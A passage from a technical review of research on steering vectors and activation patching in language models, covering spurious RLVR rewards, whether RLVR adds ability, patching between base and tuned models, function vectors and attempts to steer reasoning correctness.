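The borrowed vectors provide 74% of the model's own gain with the tag prompt, but none of it with the box prompt. Either the vectors work only with the prompt used to train them, or much of their benefit came from offsetting the effects of the tag prompt, which lowers the untrained score from 11.8 to 3.3. If the scoring program looked for boxes, as in the earlier study, that score is low partly because correct answers without boxes weren't counted. The published table doesn't show which explanation is right, so transfer alone isn't evidence that the vectors improve reasoning.

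### A reward for boxes alone

The reward in these experiments combines correctness with a box, so it helps to know what rewarding the box alone would do. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ordinary RLVR on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding any response with something inside a box, right or wrong. It also tested rewarding responses at random and rewarding only particular wrong answers.

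The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The gains below come from these training runs and from two changes to the text around the question:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 29.1 |
| Reward for chosen wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random reward | 21.4 |
| Reward for any box | 13.8 |
| No training, response begins "Let's solve this using Python." | 15.0 |
| No training, meaningless placeholder text as the prompt | 19.4 |

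The last result comes from *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the Spurious Rewards team. The placeholder was lorem ipsum filler text, and it beat every proper prompt the team tried.

Rewarding the model for boxing its answer produces almost half the gain of the true reward, but the outputs suggest that much of this gain comes from writing code more often rather than from better formatting. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the result. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. Under the box reward, the share with code quickly rose to around 90%.

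Shao and colleagues followed all 500 questions through the first 150 training steps, and their percentages give these numbers of additional right answers:

| Method before → after | Box reward: questions | Extra right answers | True reward: questions | Extra right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python → Python | 314 | 21 | 165 | 14 |
| Python → prose | 11 | −2 | 160 | 32 |
| Prose → Python | 152 | 83 | 72 | 36 |
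| Prose → prose | 23 | 8 | 103 | 62 |
| All | 500 | 110 | 500 | 144 |

The box reward's gain is larger here than after the full 300 steps. Three-quarters of it comes from questions on which the model switched from prose to Python. Elicitation would produce this pattern, but the scorer may have missed right answers in some of the prose solutions it marked wrong.

Forcing the model to open with the sentence about Python works much like typing "To", but an opening helps only when it starts a procedure that the model is good at. The same sentence lowered accuracy by 19.4 points in Qwen2.5-7B, which writes a lot of code but does worse with it, and by 21.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't normally use code.

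The researchers also tried to block this route by rewarding a boxed answer only if the response contained no Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then stopped improving. This fits their explanation, but the new reward also pushes the model towards prose, its weaker method, and any resulting drop in accuracy could have hidden a real gain from formatting.

The effect of random rewards is harder to explain, since they carry no information. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace it to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The upward and downward pushes from random rewards cancel on average, but clipping leaves a small push towards whatever the model already does often, which for this model includes writing Python. When they turned clipping off, accuracy no longer rose reliably.

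*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute over this result and finds it unresolved. Some researchers argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter. Others suspect that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

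Steering that elicits what a model already knows can bring out a memorised answer as well as a method, and pass@k counts both as correct. The obvious check is to test on problems written after the model's training. On AIME 2025, the weak and uninformative rewards in Shao and colleagues' study changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and the true reward did clearly better.

Reward-trained vectors do reasonably well on this check. They raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 3.3% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 3.3% to 15.4% for the 14B Qwen model. These figures are rough because the test has only 30 problems, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. Still, memorised answers are unlikely to explain the larger gains.

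The starting scores may also be too low. In their essay on reinforcement-learning baselines, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* among the papers they criticise. They argue that recommended sampling settings, better answer parsing and a few examples in the prompt could reproduce much of what such training elicits, and that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat those changes. The placeholder result supports their argument. If filler text adds 19.4 points, the usual prompt must be suppressing much of what Qwen2.5-Math-7B can do, and a steering vector tested with that prompt gets credit for restoring ability the model already had.

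### Does RLVR add any ability?

If RLVR only brings out what a model can already do, that would help explain why a few vectors can replace it. Yue and colleagues make the best-known case for this view. They used pass@k to compare base and trained models on mathematics, testing Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts.

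Training seems to have made correct solutions more frequent while reducing the range of problems the model could solve. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base models were to produce the trained models' solutions, and found that these were already among the solutions the base models would produce. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

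Scoring errors probably don't undermine this conclusion. The base models received no worked examples and often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses. If the scorer missed some of their right answers, their true pass@k would be even higher. Lucky guesses are a bigger concern, because a model that varies its answers more will hit the right one more often by accident. On the hardest AIME 2024 questions that the base model solved, a manual check found valid reasoning for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. For the trained model, it was 4 of 6. These results make guessing less of a concern, but they cover very few questions.

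*Spurious Rewards* provides some evidence that accuracy gains aren't only changes in format. When the model was trained with the true reward, its accuracy on questions it answered in prose both before and after training rose from 28% to 88%, which accounted for 62 of its 144 additional right answers. Its use of Python first increased, then fell as its prose answers became more accurate. Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers teaches the model more than a preference for code. True rewards also improved OLMo models that gained almost nothing from uninformative rewards.

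These results show that the true reward does more than the others, but not that it adds ability. The untrained model might solve the same prose questions given 64 attempts at each, as a smaller Qwen model did in Du and colleagues' test. The trained model also chose which questions to leave in prose, presumably those on which prose had come to work well.

A better objection is that Yue and colleagues tested models from particular public recipes, and thousands of training steps might add what a few hundred don't. They name continued scaling as one way reinforcement learning might go beyond the base model. Du and colleagues' longer run produced more right answers, but we can't tell whether it added new ability without many samples from the starting model on the same questions.

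The dispute matters less for the vectors because they match RLVR at the scale where the evidence for elicitation is strongest. If longer training does add ability, it is an open question whether a constant vector could match that too.

### Vectors from good and bad reasoning

Most steering vectors come from contrasts rather than rewards. *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich, 2025) looks for a reasoning direction this way in two small Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

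The researchers recorded activations on problems the model solved correctly and subtracted the activations recorded on negative examples. Asking the model for wrong answers to use as negatives worked badly, since giving a wrong answer on request may take good reasoning. Actual mistakes were also imperfect, because some were acceptable answers that didn't match the answer key, so the researchers also tried random strings of characters. They took the direction along which the differences varied most and added it at the middle layer, at many strengths.

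The Pythia models completed sentences ending in phrases such as "John gave the groceries to", where the correct name appears earlier in the sentence. Steering improved accuracy slightly but hardly changed the average probability of the correct name. Accuracy improved mainly when the two names came in the opposite order from the examples used to build the vector, which suggests to the researchers that the vector encodes the name's position.

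Mistral also improved on short deduction questions about which animals fear which. For these questions and the name task, Højer and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to all the answers in the dataset instead of extracting an answer from its text, because small models often state a right answer in a form that an exact match would reject. This method rules out a gain from answers becoming easier to extract, so the result is more convincing than a rise in generated accuracy would be. A vector could still raise the score by shifting the model towards certain answers regardless of the question.

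On GSM8K, Mistral wrote out its solutions and a program extracted the answers, so formatting could again affect the score. Accuracy rose at some strengths, but the paper shows the gains only in graphs, without extraction rates or output lengths. One published pair of responses shows a change in content. In the problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. Without steering, Mistral added 2 and ½ and answered 2.5. With steering, it first wrote that half as much white fibre is 1 bolt, and answered 3.

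That correction has nothing to do with layout, but we can't tell from one example how common such changes were. Mistral may well get the robe question right in some unsteered attempts too, and the study has no pass@k results to check this.

The GSM8K gain also came from a negative strength, which moves the activations the opposite way along the direction. The method used to find the direction doesn't determine which end is positive, so the experimenters had to learn the useful sign from the results. They tried strengths from −3 to 3 on Mistral, and accuracy jumped up and down between neighbouring values, so the best result probably overstates the real effect. Choosing the strength on one set of questions and reporting accuracy on another would fix this.

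A vector made from the animal questions raised GSM8K accuracy by almost the same amount as one made from GSM8K itself. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that both vectors capture something general about reasoning. The result would be equally likely if both captured something less interesting, such as the difference between ordinary text and random characters, or if many modest disturbances of the middle layer could change enough answers to produce a peak somewhere on the curve. Testing random vectors of the same size at the same strengths would check the last possibility, but Højer and colleagues don't report doing so.

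## What carries over when activations are copied from a tuned model into its base model?

Unlike a steering vector, which is the same for every problem, patched activations are computed separately for each one. When a researcher copies activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model while both process the same question, those activations may already contain the tuned model's answer. If the base model then scores as well as the tuned one, the copied activations may have given it a better format, a better method or just the answer.

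### Copying in both directions

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but usually not its architecture, so every layer, attention head and token position in the base model has a counterpart in the tuned one. The researcher runs both models on a prompt x, picks some part of the network, and overwrites the base model's activations there:

h_base(x) ← h_tuned(x)

After receiving the tuned model's activations, the base model finishes the computation with its own weights. If it then behaves like the tuned model, those activations are sufficient to produce the new behaviour in the base model. Copying the base model's activations into the tuned model tests necessity. If the tuned model loses the behaviour, it was relying on the activations that were replaced. Neither result implies the other, just as adding a feature and removing it can have very different effects.

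### Choosing the measure

Many patching studies skip text generation and compare the probabilities of two possible next words:

logit difference = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

This measure needs no extractor, but it can reflect just a preference for one answer symbol. Suppose a base model answers B to every two-option question. The correct answer is then A on every question it gets wrong. If a researcher tests only those questions, a patch that simply favours A will seem to correct them all.

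In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) takes several precautions against this. The study asked six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after post-training, whether German texts were written by a person or by an AI. Each text's score is log P("KI") − log P("Mensch") (German for "AI" and "human"), averaged over both orders of the two words in the prompt. On short chat messages, the base model OLMo 2 answered "AI" 89% of the time with one order and never with the other.

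Laubrock then measured how well the scores rank the texts:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and z converts that chance to a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the ranking is no better than chance, and a negative d′ means human texts tend to score higher than AI texts. Favouring one word equally for all texts raises every score by the same amount, so d′ doesn't change.

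Accuracy on generated text depends both on which answer the model favours and on whether the extractor can find it.

### Patches that contain the answer

After the last layer, only the unembedding remains. Copying the tuned model's whole residual stream at that point makes the base model output more or less what the tuned model would have, on any task, including ones the base model can't do. Copying from an earlier layer leaves more of the computation to the base model, but the tuned model may have computed the answer well before the last layer.

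The best-known study of this kind, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), tested whether Llama-7B could keep track of what was in seven boxes. The model read descriptions such as "The apple is in box F" and then had to complete "Box F contains the". It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the objects. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, although nobody had trained them to keep track of boxes.

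Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-7B kept its full 66% accuracy when they disabled all but 72 of its attention heads. With only the same heads, the tuned models scored 72% to 73%. One group of these heads works out the position of the right object in the list, another passes the position on, and a third, the "Value Fetcher" heads, looks up the object at that position. When the team copied the outputs of the tuned models' Value Fetcher heads into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to match the tuned models'.

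Formatting is unlikely to explain this, because the prompt calls for only the name of an object. But the Value Fetcher heads output the object itself, so the patch probably copied the answer into Llama-7B. Copying activations from the heads that pass on the object's position also produced a substantial gain. This result is more informative, because Llama-7B still used its own heads to look up the object.

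The team's other experiments show how to tell these cases apart. They copied activations between runs of the same model on different problems. In the first prompt, the book is in box A, the cup in B and the computer in C. In the second, the document is in X, the pot in Y and the cross in Z. If the first prompt asks about box B, copying its Value Fetcher outputs into the second run tends to make the model answer "cup", a word that doesn't occur in the second prompt. If the first prompt asks about the third box, copying the outputs of the heads that handle position makes the model answer "cross", the third object in the second prompt.

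The same test works between a tuned model and its base model. The researcher runs the tuned model on problem B and copies its activations into the base model while the base model runs on problem A. The two problems need different answers, and their wording must be similar so that their token positions line up.

| Base model's response to A after a patch from B | What the patch probably carries |
|---|---|
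| The answer to B | The answer, or something that fixes it |
| An answer that combines A with part of B | An intermediate result |
| As much improvement on A as from a matching patch | Something the problems share, such as a format or a method |
| No improvement, and no trace of B | Details that are useless for another problem, or damage |

Only the third result would suggest that the patch works like a steering vector, and even then a lenient score is needed to tell a change in format from a change in method. Prakash and colleagues always used matching prompts when they copied activations between models, so the evidence that those patches carried the answer comes from the experiments within single models.

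### Sixteen directions for month arithmetic

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) patched a much smaller part of the model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. The model first adds ordinary numbers (June is 6, so the sum is 10) and then turns the sum into a month. It correctly answered every question with a sum of up to 12, but only 36.3% of all 1,074 questions.

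Earlier work had found that the model represents these numbers as points on circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

so with a period of 10, the numbers 3 and 13 share a point. In the model, the circles are blurred. Todd and colleagues trained a LoRA, a small set of added weights, to pull the starting month and the offset towards their ideal points at layer 18 of 32. This training never used the right answers, yet accuracy rose to 73.3%. A LoRA trained on the answers themselves reached 71.9%.

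Copying the tuned model's coordinates on the sharper circles into the original model, 14 numbers per question, raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. This suggests that the sharper circles aren't all that matters. It may be that by layer 18 the model has already used the starting month and offset to form the sum, so cleaning them up there comes too late.

They then looked for the directions along which the two models' activations differed most, and copied only those:

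| Directions copied, of 4,096 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the model trained on circles | 49.2% | 53.7% | 68.9% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| From the model trained on answers | 54.1% | 57.3% | 65.5% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Random directions | 36.4% | 36.4% | 36.5% | 37.2% | – |

Todd and colleagues report that 16 directions recover about 91% to 94% of the tuned models' performance. These figures are ratios of accuracies, and by that measure a patch that did nothing would still recover about half. As a share of the accuracy gained from tuning, they recover 88% for the model trained on circles and 82% for the one trained on answers.

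To find out what the 16 directions carry, the team filled them with values from other questions:

| Source of the copied values | Trained on circles | Trained on answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same question | 68.9% | 65.5% |
| Average over questions with the same sum | 60.5% | 62.9% |
| Another question with the same sum | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Another question with the same offset | 13.8% | 19.1% |
| Another question with the same starting month | 13.1% | 16.6% |

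The last two rows are the closest thing to a mismatched-problem test in this literature. Accuracy fell far below the unpatched 36.3%, whereas a patch that carried a format or a general improvement in arithmetic would have helped whichever question it came from. We would expect this drop if the model were answering the other question. Counting how often it gave that question's answer would confirm this, but Todd and colleagues report only accuracy on the original question.

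They conclude that the directions mainly carry the sum, which is nearly the answer. But the directions may carry the month instead. Two questions with the same sum always have the same answer, so these swaps can't distinguish the two possibilities. One could check by averaging the activations over questions that share a final month but have different sums, such as 10, 22 and 34. The average should work about as well as before if the directions carry the month, but less well if they carry the sum, because averaging would blur it.

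If the base model receives a sum of 34 from the patch and answers October, it can already do the last step and was failing at the addition. If it receives October itself, the patch shows nothing about its abilities.

Todd and colleagues score whichever of the twelve month names the model gives the highest probability. They chose this method for simplicity, but it also rules out format well enough as an explanation for the scores, because every output counts as a readable answer. Even among all tokens, the most probable one was a month for 99.3% of the questions.

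It is harder to say whether the tuned models gained competence. Solved examples in the prompt raised the original model's accuracy to 44.4% at best, so a few examples can't easily bring out the gain. But the model had to name the month immediately. None of the comparisons let it write out the addition first or sampled many answers per question, and either change might recover much of the gain.

Copying a few directions is not always enough, either. The same team trained the model to predict line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width, which is itself a formatting task. Their internal training reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Copying the top 16 directions raised the base model's error to 16.1, and it took 1,024 directions to recover about two-thirds of the improvement.

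### When the behaviour is a format

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies formatting. The team compared base and instruction-tuned models on six instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing everything in capitals. For each instruction, they built a steering vector in the usual way, from the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction. They then measured how far a patch moved the base model's activations towards this vector.

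We would expect this method to find format vectors, so its success isn't evidence about whether vectors can improve answers. A patch could also score well by shifting the activations without changing the text, so Sun and colleagues also checked strict compliance on IFEval. They left out the IFEval instructions for which the vectors were too weak, which also favours the method.

Their method copies weights instead of activations. It replaces the weights of one attention head or one neuron in the base model with the tuned model's and runs the modified model on the same prompt. This avoids the problem with late layers, because weights are the same for every question and so can't carry over the tuned model's answer to a particular one.

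For the instruction to write in capitals, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of those heads sharply reduced compliance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. So the heads seem to pass on a signal that the neurons help create. A successful activation patch therefore doesn't show that training changed the patched component, which may only relay what an earlier one produced.

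In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested formats and abilities in the same way. When a transformer generates a token, it uses vectors called keys and values, which are stored for all earlier positions in the KV cache. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on twelve narrow tasks, then had each original model generate a response using the trained model's cache of the prompt. The original models could already follow instructions, so "base" here means only "before the extra training".

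Response conventions mostly carried over. With the trained model's cache, the original Qwen2.5-7B answered English questions in German 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the training learning rate. Writing only in lowercase also carried over, but only about half the time in this model. Extracting records as JSON and converting requests into a formal notation did not carry over at all, and writing out the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian words carried over only partly.

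The reverse patch gave a matching result. Trained models given the original model's cache of the prompt mostly stopped answering in German but could still do the extraction and conversion tasks. Extending the patch to the generated tokens disrupted both tasks. However, 17% to 41% of the conversion outputs became endless repetitions, so part of the loss on that task is damage from the patch.

For German and the other conventions, most of the effect comes from copying activations at a few positions. These include the system prompt, the fixed text that comes before the user's question in two of the models. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the system prompt's cache is the same for every question. Copying that part alone is therefore equivalent to a patch from a different problem, and it can't contain an answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this moved the base model's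 next-word probabilities well towards those of the trained model for several conventions. Loos and Eberle therefore suggest that this kind of training may act like a learned steering vector that the model adds to its own activations on the prompt.

The contrast with abilities is probably real, but the grading may exaggerate it. A JSON record counts as correct only if every field matches, and a converted request only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model could score 0% even if its outputs had mostly the right content. The result also applies only to ordinary fine-tuning, not to caches in general. Loos and Eberle cite other studies in which caches trained for the purpose matched fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

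Whether the tuned model's own cache is necessary for a behavior also depends on the training recipe. Qwen2.5-7B tuned at the standard learning rate stopped answering in German when it was given the original model's cache. When tuned at twenty times that rate, it still answered in German 86% of the time.

### Information that the base model doesn't use

A tuned model can also gain by making better use of information the base model already has. Laubrock found this with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Simple classifiers trained on the activations told true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models didn't reflect this. Post-training fixed those answers. Because d′ is calculated from next-word probabilities and ignores a constant preference for "True" or "False", the improvement can't be a format gain. It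 looks like elicitation, since the information was already in the base models.

For judging who wrote a text, post-training had the opposite effect and lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. To find where the change happens, Laubrock copied activations between base models and versions fine-tuned on example dialogues. These are the values of d′ for one pair, Apertus 1.5 8B, on textbook summaries, with patches at layer 16 of 32:

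| Activations copied from the other model | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| At the text being judged | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| At the question after the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

The two models' representations of the text are interchangeable at this depth. The models differ in what the later positions take from the text. OLMo 2 gave the same result at this layer, but in the lower layers of Apertus the text positions also carried part of the difference.

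The base model fell to −0.42, far below the tuned model's own −0.04, so combining the two models has some effect of its own. The positions after the text may also already contain the verdict by layer 16. Laubrock always copied between runs on the same text, so the results can't rule this out. One test would be to copy the activations from the positions after a human text into a run on an AI text. If the verdict itself was copied, the model should then give the answer it gives for the human text.

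### Function vectors and task vectors

Two well-known kinds of vector use activations from different problems by design. To make a function vector, researchers take prompts with solved examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, average the outputs of selected attention heads, and add up the averages. To make a task vector, they take the whole residual stream at one layer from such a prompt. They then apply the vector to a new word with no examples:

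h ← αh + λv

A function vector is added to the stream (α = 1), while a task vector replaces it (α = 0, λ = 1). Neither vector can contain the answer for the new word. If the model now gives the right antonym, the vector has specified the task, and the knowledge of antonyms was already in the model. Some of the benefit may also come from the format of the answer, as it did with the solved examples that Long and colleagues tested.

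How often this works varies greatly. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The eleven tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation in both directions between English and four other languages. For each combination of model and task, they compared accuracy with the vector to accuracy with five examples in the prompt:

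| Share of combinations that reach at least | 50% of five-example accuracy | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Even these figures are biased upward, because Da Silva and colleagues used accuracy on the test words to choose the best layer for each combination and, for the "best settings" row, the best strength and number of heads as well. Matching the score also doesn't show that a vector recreates the activations that real examples would have produced.

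The failures show few clear patterns. Function vectors did poorly at translating from English in many models. Post-training tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors work worse. Task vectors were tested in seven models with at least 13 billion parameters and worked reasonably well in all of them.

Function vectors are built on the assumption that a few attention heads are responsible for a task, which is sometimes false. For capital cities in Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the model's total, and it kept improving up to 512. Someone who tried only the ten or so heads that are enough in GPT-J, one of the first models studied, would have concluded that the vector doesn't work in Mistral.

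## Can a fixed direction change the reasoning itself?

A function vector can make a model answer in Spanish, but the answer alone doesn't show how the vector did it. The vector might put the model into the state that real translation examples would have produced, which later layers then use to work out the answer. Or it might just make certain words more likely. The difference matters for a direction that is supposed to improve reasoning, because pushing the model towards an output helps only when somebody already knows which output is right.

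### Editing a running state

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task in which the two possibilities lead to different answers. A model reads a list of moves and tracks the resulting state. One version uses the symmetries of a square, where doing a quarter turn before a flip instead of after it changes the result by half a turn. Each state consists of one of four regions, which depends only on how often each move occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on the order of the moves. A second version, based on the quaternions, has the same regions but a different rule for the bit.

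They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the region and the bit after every move. Then they averaged its activations at layer 12 for each state, at the token where the model has just written the bit, and found a space of 16 dimensions that separates the two values of the bit. They call this space a register. The edit, known as a rank-16 edit because of those 16 dimensions, is

h′ = h + P(μ_flipped − μ_current)

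Here μ_current is the average for the state the model has written, and μ_flipped is the average for the state with the same region and the opposite bit. P keeps only the part of the difference between these averages that lies in the register. The written letter stays the same.

If the model works from the edited state, it should apply the next move to that state. Shih and colleagues tested this on cases where the edited and original states lead to different next bits. The model wrote the bit that follows from the edited state 80% of the time in the quaternion version and 91% in the square version. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or outside the register, produced that bit about 2% of the time.

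The edit could still be pushing the model towards a particular answer, so they kept the edited state the same and swapped the next move for one that should lead to the other bit. The model's answer matched the actual move more often than the alternative one, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the square version. When they copied in the state from another sequence, where the next bit had been the opposite one, the model followed the move in its own prompt 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. This shows that the edit supplies a state and not an answer. Most patching studies lack this kind of mismatched-problem test.

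The edit works only because of how the researchers trained the model. When they trained another copy on the same moves but showed it only the final states, the edit did no better than chance. Mistral-7B, trained to write its running state, followed the edited state even more reliably, in 93% and 94% of cases.

In these tests, the researchers supplied the correct trace up to the edit. When the Qwen model wrote its own trace instead, the edit redirected the next bit 66% of the time in the quaternion version and 90% in the square version. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% and 85% of cases, respectively. These figures exclude traces with a mistake before the edit, which were more than half of the quaternion traces.

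So an internal edit can change what a model reasons from. But even though one direction was enough in the quaternion version and two in the square version, this differs from ordinary steering because whoever makes the edit has to know the current bit. Flipping it from 0 to 1 takes the opposite push from flipping it from 1 to 0. The edits also made the answers wrong, since the moves in the prompt hadn't changed. Correcting a real mistake this way would require knowing where it was and what the state should have been.

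Written reasoning can also undo an edit. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports an experiment with objects that swap places. Copying in the state from another history changed the model's immediate answer about where an object was. The researchers then repeated the edit on 40 such cases with the model's reasoning mode on. The model wrote out the starting positions, applied the swaps again and recovered the original state. Shih and colleagues' model probably behaves differently because it learned in training to continue from the last state it wrote.

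### Function vectors at natural size

Shih and colleagues also built a function vector for the quaternion task. It produced the intended next bit in 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the register edit, but at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the register. Two edits can therefore have similar effects on the output while changing very different things inside the model.

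They then asked whether function vectors for ordinary language tasks recreate an activation that the model produces naturally. They gave Qwen2.5-7B ten examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B ten examples of translating English into Spanish. Each prompt also had a shuffled version, with the same words but the wrong answers beside them. Every test began with the shuffled prompt and measured how far an edit moved the model towards the right answer:

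effect = average gain in log P(right answer) − log P(other answer), divided by the gain from a reference patch

The reference patch replaces the last token's activations with those from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. It made both models choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts.

| Edit to the shuffled run | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the correct prompt, all later layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
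| Activation from the correct prompt, one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, usual size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function vector for the other task, usual size | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, usual size | 0.18 | −0.32 |

At its usual size, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled runs in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Scaling it down to the length of that difference removed almost all its effect. Copying the natural activation at one layer gave less than 2% of the reference effect. The vectors therefore work without recreating what the model normally does at that layer. Che and Li's feature for unfamiliar names also had a large effect only at unnatural strengths.

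The comparison with the reference patch is somewhat unfair to the one-layer patch. The reference includes the last layer, where the activation already contains the answer, so it was almost certain to succeed. Shih and colleagues also built the function vectors from attention heads in later layers than those where they added the vectors, so the natural activation at the earlier layer could hardly contain those heads' output. The vectors may still recreate a natural state at a later layer, or one spread over several token positions.

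Two other tests make this less likely, at least for a state that forms early. When the researchers added a vector and subtracted it a few layers later, its task-specific effect disappeared, so the layers in between had not turned it into something that persists without the vector. When they changed which of two labels stood for the right answer, the vector's effect did not switch to the new label, so the vector can't be a general signal for "correct answer".

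In Qwen, the vector for the other task worked at least as well as the intended one, while in Llama only the intended vector worked. The comparison covers one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there, so it can't establish a general difference between the two model families.

### Directions that predict right answers

To correct a mistake, a model needs some signal that it has made one, and researchers can often find such a signal in its activations. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tested whether pushing the activations along the direction of this signal improves the answers. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters from scratch on ChainSearch, a version of the Countdown numbers game. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, the model might write 6 × 75 = 450, then BACK to abandon that attempt.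 It might then write 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425, and finish with the expression (10 × 50) − 75. After each step, a program can determine exactly whether the target can still be reached.

The model solves 71% of the problems in ChainSearch. A program can parse the final expression in 99.3% of its outputs, so better formatting could raise the score by at most 0.7 percentage points. This makes ChainSearch an unusually clean test of whether steering can improve the reasoning.

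Linear probes on the activations predicted whether a trace would end in a right answer. Their AUC was about 0.94 by the end of the trace, where 0.5 would be chance. Prediction is easier at that point because the model has written most of its solution, but the probes also did better than chance near the beginning.

The team made steering vectors from the probes and from the difference in mean activations between right and wrong traces. They also trained vectors directly to make a correct final expression more likely. Then they solved each problem with and without a vector. These are some of the results for vectors added at attention heads, each on the same 256 problems:

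| Vector | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 5 | 4 |
| Directly trained | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, all heads | 3 | 7 |

Steering at other layers, strengths and positions in the trace did no better. Adding a vector at more points changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. The vectors also changed trace length, how often the model backtracked and whether its final expression was readable, but without any consistent pattern.

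A small benefit is still possible. Steering corrected five answers and spoiled three, which is compatible with a true gain of up to about 3 percentage points. Nwadike and colleagues also chose at least some of the steering strengths from results on only 16 problems, so they could have missed a better setting.

The trained vectors were also trained on a harder task than the reward-trained vectors of Sinii and colleagues. Training kept the model's original trace fixed and adjusted the vector to make a correct expression more likely at the end. If the trace was wrong, the vector could succeed only by making the model contradict it. Rewarding complete new solutions might produce a vector that improves the search itself, but Nwadike and colleagues didn't try this.

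The ChainSearch model may also have had no unused method for a vector to trigger, because it learned one procedure and uses it on every problem. A general model may know a good method but fail to start it.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA. This model did have substantial ability left to elicit, since taking the most common of ten answers raised its accuracy on the test set by 7.4 points. Liu identified questions that the model got right in at least six of ten attempts, and examined the attempts in which it got them wrong. Liu calls these errors "overthinking", but only as a label for the pattern.

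A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors 71.6% of the time. Always guessing the more common kind of error would have been right 66.7% of the time, so the signal was reliable but weak. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering with fixed vectors, varying the vector's source and strength and the number of layers. The main method changed accuracy on 1,273 questions by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Nine settings on Qwen2.5-7B gave changes between −0.9 and +0.8 points.

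Adding the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones in general was much worse and lowered the score by 12.1 points. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers. It moved them towards one option letter, as a simple preference for a symbol would.

To check that the code worked, Liu used the same method to steer refusal. The model refused 4 of 50 borderline requests without steering and 9 at the best setting. Steering in the opposite direction made little difference. The effect was modest, but it shows that the vectors could influence a simple decision even though they failed to correct medical answers.

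### Features that respond to words

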